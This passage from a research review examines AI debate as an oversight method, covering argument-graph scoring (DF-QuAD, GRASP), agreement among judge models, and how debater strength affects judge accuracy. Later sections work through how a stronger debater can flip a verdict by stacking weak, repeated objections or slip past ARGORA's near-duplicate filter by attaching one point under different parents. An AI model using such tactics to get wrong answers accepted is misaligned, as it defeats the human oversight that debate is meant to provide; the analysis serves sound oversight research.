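Han and colleagues tested whether the effect of the DF-QuAD formula depends on the confidence of Perplexity Decider, the model that supplies the root's starting score. They grouped debate cases by Decider's confidence and compared its verdicts with DF-QuAD's on the deeper graphs. DF-QuAD helped most when Decider's confidence was near 0.5. When it was 0.8 or more, DF-QuAD fixed 25 errors and made 33 new ones, lowering accuracy in that group by 0.63 points.

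These figures imply that the confident group had about 1,270 of the 2,186 cases. The formula gained 31 cases overall, so it must have gained about 39 among the other 900 or so, which is more than 4 percentage points.

DF-QuAD's arithmetic explains part of the pattern. A claim that starts at 0.55 fails if the attackers' pooled strength exceeds the supporters' by more than 0.09, but one that starts at 0.9 fails only if the gap is more than 0.44. The arguments therefore change more verdicts when Decider has low confidence, which is also when it is most likely to be wrong.

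The losses in the confident group could be due to chance. If the formula were equally likely to fix an error or make one, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 33 would happen about 36% of the time. Using the arguments only when confidence is below 0.8 would have given 8 more correct verdicts, but that cut-off would need testing on new debates.

The groups don't measure calibration either. They use Decider's confidence from before the formula runs, and they don't show how often claims with a final strength of 0.8 were true.

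### Agreement between judges

Judges are consistent if they reach similar conclusions about the same debate, whether or not those conclusions are right. *GRASP*, published in May 2026, reports that language models are much more consistent when they only score pairs of arguments and a formula calculates the conclusion from those scores.

Five models wrote arguments on 50 motions, such as whether to break up technology monopolies. In one set, each debate had 40 arguments written independently. In the other, a model debated itself over ten turns and produced 20 arguments. Six judge models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 Chat, then ranked the arguments. The table gives the average Kendall correlation between two judges' rankings:

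| How the ranking is made | Independent arguments | Ten-turn debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge ranks from the full text | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| The judge also gets a definition of the criterion | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| The judge scores pairs and a formula ranks | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Two judges put about two-thirds of the pairs in the same order with the full text and about four-fifths with the formula. Agreement about the best arguments improved less, as the average overlap between two judges' top three rose from about 40% to 50%.

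The differences can be large. Five judges who read the full text of the debate ranked one argument for requiring search warrants 5th, 7th, 17th, 19th and 20th out of 20. With the formula, the same argument ranked first for five judges and second for the sixth.

### How the GRASP formula works

Each judge scores every ordered pair of arguments from 0 to 1 for how strongly the first attacks the second. For 40 arguments, that takes 1,560 scores. The formula then works out defences: if c attacks b and b attacks r, then c defends r, with a weight equal to the product of the two attack scores. Every argument starts at 1, and each round updates its score:

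new sⱼ = 0.1 × sⱼ + 0.9 × (1 + 0.6 × Σ Dₖⱼsₖ) / (1 + Σ Wᵢⱼsᵢ)

Wᵢⱼ is how strongly argument i attacks argument j, and Dₖⱼ is how strongly argument k defends it. Strong attackers lower the score by increasing the denominator, and strong defenders raise it by increasing the numerator. Each update keeps a tenth of the old score to steady the process, and the updates repeat until the scores stop changing.

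In the captain's case, suppose both attacks score 1. Nothing attacks the gangway log, so it stays at 1. The alibi falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and the main claim ends at (1 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.5) = 1.07. Without the log, the alibi would stay at 1 and the claim would fall to 0.5. The engineer's report has no effect on the claim, because this version of the formula uses only attacks. The claim ends with a higher score than the log, even though only the claim is attacked. Since scores can exceed 1, they can't be probabilities.

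*GRASP* includes a proof that the scores always settle if the weights on attack and defence are small enough. The experiments used an attack weight of 1, which is well above that limit. For example, GPT-5.2 Chat found ten attackers of the search-warrant argument, with an average attack score of 0.42, and the proof applies to that debate only if the attack weight is about 0.06 or less. The rankings settled anyway, though the proof doesn't guarantee this at the weight used.

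### Why the definition didn't help

The judges who got a definition were told to rank arguments by "structural sufficiency". An argument has this property if every argument that attacks it is itself attacked. That is a yes-or-no test, so if 30 of 40 arguments pass, the definition gives no way to rank those 30. The formula gives graded scores, so it rarely leaves arguments tied.

Some of the rankings may also have been faulty. When given the definition and 40 arguments, DeepSeek V3.2 was the judge furthest from the consensus, at an average distance of about 3,600 swaps. Two complete rankings of 40 arguments can differ by at most 780 swaps, so some of its answers probably repeated arguments or listed ones that didn't exist. This control therefore shows that one definition failed, and a graded criterion with worked examples might do better.

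### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement alone doesn't show that judges are accurate, since six judges who listed the arguments alphabetically would agree perfectly. Putting every judge's scores through the same formula also removes one source of disagreement. But the formula doesn't account for all of the agreement, because the models' pair scores were also correlated, mostly between 0.55 and 0.95. The same prompt could also pick out matching points and counterpoints that people had written.

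Yet the models disagreed about how many attacks there were. In one debate, some models gave a positive attack score to at least 95% of the pairs, while others did so for 50% to 65%. A ranking can stay similar despite these differences because it depends mainly on the relative strength of the attacks, but a graph that lists attacks only as present or absent would differ greatly between models.

The experiments had no correct answers to compare the rankings with, so all six judges could be making the same mistake. *GRASP* states that the scores measure neither truth nor persuasion, and they showed little relation to people's ratings of how convincing arguments were.

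More agreement can make a panel of judges less accurate. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. Any two agree on 58% of debates, and the majority is right on 84%. If a new method makes them always agree but leaves each judge's accuracy at 70%, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are calibrated either. If five judges all give the same verdicts with 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time, they agree perfectly but are overconfident by 20 percentage points. The rankings in *GRASP* don't include confidence levels, so their calibration can't be checked.

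### Comparing confidence across formats

None of these studies measures calibration for the same judge in both formats. Zhou and colleagues report Brier scores but do not use a judge, and Han and colleagues compare Text-Judge and Graph-Judge only on accuracy.

With a small change, Han and colleagues' experiment could also compare the judges' calibration. Both judges would state a probability with each verdict, which would give Brier scores for the same cases and arguments. The most informative version would use a graph with links but no scores, because a judge that sees a number beside the claim may repeat it, and the Brier score would then reflect the calibration of the model that supplied the number. The test should also measure whether confidence rises more than accuracy, because a graph can look rigorous even when its links are wrong.

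## Judging when one or both debaters are stronger

A judge's accuracy also depends on the debaters' skill. If both improve together, each can answer the other's better arguments, and the judge may see more of the evidence. If only one improves, that debater may win even when it is wrong. Most experiments test equally skilled debaters, but any protection a graph gives the judge matters most when one debater is stronger.

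### Equal and unequal debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured debater strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The ratings predict how often a judge will pick one debater's answer over the other's:

Win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

Here E₁ and E₂ are the two debaters' ratings. Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately on defending correct and incorrect answers, and the ratings were generally higher for correct answers.

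Suppose this advantage is worth 100 points to every debater. The formula then gives the judge's accuracy:

| Debaters | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equally strong | 64% |
| The debater with the correct answer is 200 points stronger | 85% |
| The debater with the wrong answer is 200 points stronger | 36% |

If the stronger debater is right half the time, the judge's average accuracy is 60%, only 4 points lower than with equal debaters. The average therefore doesn't show how badly the judge does when the stronger debater is wrong. In such cases, the judge in this model does better than a coin toss only if the advantage of defending the truth is larger than the stronger debater's lead in skill.

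In Ng and colleagues' debates between small models, GPT-4o mini was also much less accurate when the weaker model defended the correct answer, though still better than chance.

### When both debaters improve

The main experiments with equal debaters date from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. To make a debater more persuasive, they sampled up to 32 versions of each argument and had another model pick the most convincing one. They calculated ratings from debates between different models, then measured judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model.

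Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. When both debaters were the 16-sample version of GPT-4-Turbo, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right about 76% of the time. The same judge scored 48% with only the question and answers, and 92.5% with the full story. Stronger debaters also gained more from defending the correct answer. But when an adviser had no opponent, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

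Human judges were also less accurate with two lower-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though ratings based on model judges' verdicts put the two 139 points apart. People and models may find different arguments convincing, so a debater that is strong with one judge may not be strong with another.

The effect was weaker on a wider range of questions. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, on text-only questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Judge accuracy rose with debater rating when the judge couldn't see the source article, but changed little when judge and debaters had the same information. Choosing the best of four arguments raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without significantly improving the judge's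 accuracy.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters instead of selecting their best arguments. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, became 4 points more accurate, although the training never used the correct answers.

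The debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story after training as before. This suggests that persuasion and accuracy rose together partly because quoting evidence was a good way to win. An argument graph keeps this benefit only if the extractor preserves the quotations.

### Both sides matter more than rebuttals

Arnesen and colleagues also tested which part of a debate helps the judge. In the single-adviser version, a model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. They then added the other side in stages:

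| What the judge reads | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68 |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72 |
| Both advisers together, neither having seen the other's case | 75 |
| A debate in which each side can reply | 77 |

Seven of the nine points came from hearing both sides, without any rebuttal. The other two may not come from rebuttal either, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the advisers hadn't. Debates with one speech per side also helped the judge as much as debates with two.

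Other experiments showed little benefit from longer debates. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Khan and colleagues found that a GPT-4-Turbo judge stayed about as accurate over more rounds, but a GPT-3.5 judge became significantly less accurate after the second round.

Arnesen and colleagues offer two explanations: the debaters may have written poor rebuttals, or the judge may have failed to use good ones. If the rebuttals were poor, a graph would only draw attention to weak arguments, but if the judge failed to use good ones, marking which argument each one answers could help.

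Khan and colleagues' analysis of human judges' mistakes supports both explanations. They read every debate in which the human judge chose the wrong answer and recorded one or more causes for each. In 67% of these debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor evidence, and in 26% that debater hadn't answered the opponent adequately. The judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%, and the debate was hard to follow in 9%.

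A graph might prevent some mistakes caused by inattention or confusion, but it can't supply a quotation that the debater never gave. It could even make an inadequate reply do more damage to the debater's case, because an objection that nobody answers keeps its full strength in the graph.

### Weaker judges and newer models

Elasky and colleagues tested newer models in May 2026. One model wrote an answer, and a copy of that model acted as critic. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, so it didn't have to defend a position it would otherwise reject. A weaker judge saw the problem, the answer and both models' speeches. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its answer without a critic.

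Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The gains are in macro-F1 points. The last column shows how often, in a sample they reviewed, the judge worked through the answer itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge (%) | Gain from the critic | Judge checked the answer, without / with critic (%) |
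|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 73.7 / 65.2 | 14.0 | 99 / 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 / 12.5 | 14.0 | 88 / 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 / 28.8 | 15.7 | 100 / 100 |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | 67.7 / 59.0 | 1.4 | 82 / 31 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 / 53 |

The critic made a significant difference in the first three pairings but not in the last two. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as they did without it. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, so it depended partly on the instructions.

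With only five pairings to go on, Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections. In the last two pairings, the critic was barely better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judges often repeated its opinion without testing it. The debaters' lead in problem-solving doesn't explain which pairings benefited. Qwen3.5 122B led its judge by 8.5 points and gpt-oss 120B led its judge by 8.7, but only the Qwen pairing gained.

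Later speeches again added almost nothing. In the three pairings that benefited, the critic's first message accounted for the entire gain, and judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they read the whole debate or only the answer and that first message. Elasky and colleagues note that later speeches could still help train debaters, though they didn't test this.

A graph of one answer and one critique has two arguments and a single link, and that link is already obvious from the transcript. Rebuttals would give the graph more structure, but in these experiments they rarely changed the verdict. A graph might help more in debates where the critic makes several objections and the author successfully answers only some of them.

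An argument graph might also make an uncritical judge worse. A judge that repeats a critic's opinion could just as easily accept a link labelled "attacks" without checking it. Even with a graph, the judge has to read the program to check whether a counterexample breaks it.

### Speaking order and model strength

A lone adviser can persuade people to abandon correct answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from GPT-4o. When the model argued alone against a correct answer, people kept only 49.3% of their correct answers. After debates between two copies of GPT-4o, they kept 80% to 88%, depending on how sure they had been. Final accuracy was 70.1% after debates and 60.0% after hearing one adviser, which was right half the time.

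When model judges assessed debates about COVID-19 and climate claims, GPT-4o's accuracy depended on how strong the debating models were and on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first. The much smaller Qwen2.5 7B was less sensitive to speaking order, so a more capable judge isn't necessarily less affected by how a debate is presented.

Debaters can also adapt to their judge. Rahman and colleagues gave some GPT-4o judges the background and beliefs of particular human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they didn't. But both debaters had the same information and ability, so this doesn't show what would happen if only one could tailor its arguments well.

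Evidence about order is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates in which both sides spoke at once and debates in which the second speaker could reply to the first. But their judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than when answering directly. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, swapping the order of the answers sometimes reversed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, even though it was more than 98% confident both times.

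### What a graph would change

A graph can hide who spoke first or last, so a debater would gain less from having the final word. But the arguments still have to be listed in some order when the graph is given to the judge as text, and the judge may favour whichever comes first. A graph can also combine repeated arguments if the extractor recognises the repetition.

Splitting speeches into short arguments may also limit the advantage a debater gains from length. When Khan and colleagues varied the length of arguments from about 100 to 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the longer ones. This is more direct evidence of bias than the length and position effects that Sanayei and colleagues reported. A word limit can control length in a transcript too, and Khan and colleagues used one in their main experiments.

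The wording of an argument can still sway a judge who reads the graph or a model that assigns the base scores. A stronger debater can win a higher score for a weak objection by making it sound precise and well supported. If the scorer prefers polished writing, a verdict calculated from its scores will reflect that preference. *GRASP* doesn't score arguments individually, and its results showed little relation to how convincing people found the arguments, but its judges still read the text to decide how strongly one argument attacks another.

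One experiment suggests that removing persuasive prose can help judges. Khan and colleagues found that judges were much more accurate when they saw only quotations from the story than when they also saw the debaters' arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the arguments. The arguments helped debaters defend wrong answers, while the quotations mostly helped those defending correct ones.

An argument graph doesn't automatically provide this protection, because its nodes usually contain arguments rather than checked quotations. A graph that linked quotations to the claims they support or attack would be closer to the successful condition. But the debaters would still choose the quotations, so the judge would miss any evidence that neither side selected.

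### Winning by adding objections

A stronger debater can also win by making more arguments. Suppose the opponent in the captain's case adds two objections to the main claim:

- The captain's orders that morning didn't mention a leak.
- The captain gave no order about a leak before noon.

Each has a strength of 0.3, and nobody answers them. Together with the weakened alibi, which has a strength of 0.24, the attackers' pooled strength is:

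1 − (1 − 0.24) × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.628

Together, the two objections are slightly stronger than the engineer's report, which has a strength of 0.6. DF-QuAD therefore lowers the root from 0.68 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.028) = 0.486, and the claim fails. But the objections both make the same point. If the graph counted that point once, the root would be 0.566 and the claim would stand.

The table compares this with other moves the opponent could make:

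| What the opponent adds | Root |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 |
| One objection to the claim, strength 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Two objections to the claim, strength 0.3 each | 0.49 |
| Seven objections to the claim, strength 0.1 each | 0.48 |
| One attack on the gangway log, strength 0.6 | 0.51 |

An attack on the log targets the evidence that decides the case, but it would need a strength above 0.64 to reverse the verdict. Seven weak objections are enough to reverse it, so the formula can reward a debater for making many weak points instead of one good rebuttal.

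The debater defending the claim can recover easily if there is time to reply. An answer to either of the two objections, with a strength of just 0.18, would lift the root back above 0.5. Equally skilled debaters may therefore cancel out each other's extra arguments. A weaker debater may not notice that a reply is needed, or may run out of words before answering everything. If the objections come in the final speech, even a strong debater cannot respond.

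A model that reads the graph doesn't have to follow DF-QuAD and might detect that the two objections are the same, as might a judge that reads the transcript. The graph puts the objections side by side, which could make the repetition easier to spot, but showing them as separate attacks could also make them look like independent evidence.

### Filtering near-duplicates

*ARGORA* has a filter for this problem. Its developers found that repeated arguments push strengths towards 0 or 1 and make each one look unimportant, because removing one copy leaves the others in place. The filter turns each argument's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar two lists are. A similarity of 1 means that they point in the same direction. It works in two stages:

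1. It removes a new argument whose similarity to any text one level up in the graph is above 0.7. If this would remove every new argument, it keeps the least similar one.
2. It goes through the remaining arguments, starting with those least similar to the level above. It keeps each one unless its similarity to an argument already kept under the same parent is above 0.7.

The first stage takes the arguments that directly support or attack a main claim and compares them with the question and its key terms. The second stage could then catch the two objections about the captain's orders. If it dropped one, the claim's score would be 0.566.

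A capable debater could get round the filter by attaching the same point to different arguments. For example, the opponent could use "The captain wasn't on the bridge that morning" to attack the engineer's report, and "Nobody saw the captain on the bridge before noon" to support the alibi. The second stage wouldn't compare these because they have different parents. If both passed the first stage with a strength of 0.3, the report would fall to 0.42, the alibi would rise to 0.48 and the root would drop to 0.47.

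Like the merging method of Gorur and colleagues, the filter can't detect whether similar arguments rely on the same evidence. It could also remove a useful rebuttal that repeats most of the words in the argument it contradicts. For example, "The captain was not ashore all morning" differs from the alibi's main claim by one word.

The filter runs before *ARGORA* scores the arguments, so it can keep a weak version of a point and discard a better one. It also doesn't limit how many different weak objections a debater can make. A cap on the number of arguments per side would limit them, but the stronger debater would probably still use its allowance better.

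Removing repetition can reduce accuracy, as it did slightly in the experiments by Ng and colleagues. However, their arguments came from different models, whose agreement may itself be evidence, while repetition by one debater is not. A filter for AI debate should therefore record who made each argument, even if the judge doesn't see the names.

### Testing the graph against stronger debaters

None of these experiments varies both debater strength and judging format. The studies of debater strength used only transcripts, while Han and colleagues compared formats using debates between people but didn't measure the speakers' skill. *ARGORA*'s tests don't address the question either, because its experts aren't assigned opposing sides and don't compete to persuade a judge. Unless another study has varied both, no one has tested whether a graph can protect a judge from a stronger debater.

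A direct test would pair a strong debater with a weak one on questions with known answers. Each pair would debate every question twice, swapping sides in between, and similar judges would read either the transcripts or the graphs. The results might look like this:

| Format | Accuracy when the stronger debater is right (%) | Accuracy when the stronger debater is wrong (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
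| Transcript | 84 | 62 | 73 |
| Graph | 78 | 70 | 74 |

The averages are almost equal, but the graph reduces the effect of debater strength from 22 points to 8. That would be useful for preventing a skilled debater from getting a wrong answer accepted. The graph would also narrow the gap if accuracy fell in the first column and stayed at 62% in the second, but only by making the judge worse.

Supporters of graphs would expect them to improve judges' accuracy mainly when the stronger debater is wrong. The benefit should be greatest for weak judges and for long debates in which replies appear far from the arguments they answer. It should disappear if the researcher removes or scrambles the links but leaves the argument texts unchanged.

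Sceptics would expect the stronger debater to keep its advantage by choosing and wording its arguments better. They would also expect the graph to do worse than the transcript when debaters can add unlimited arguments, especially if a formula calculates the verdict. If the graph still helped under a strict limit on the number of arguments, they would expect a shortened transcript with the repetition removed to give the same benefit.

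The same experiment should also pair equally skilled debaters at several skill levels. In the 2024 studies, judges who read transcripts became somewhat more accurate as both debaters improved. If a graph removes the quotations and explanations that made those debaters useful, the accuracy of judges who read it will rise more slowly than that of transcript judges, even if the graph protects them when one debater is much stronger.
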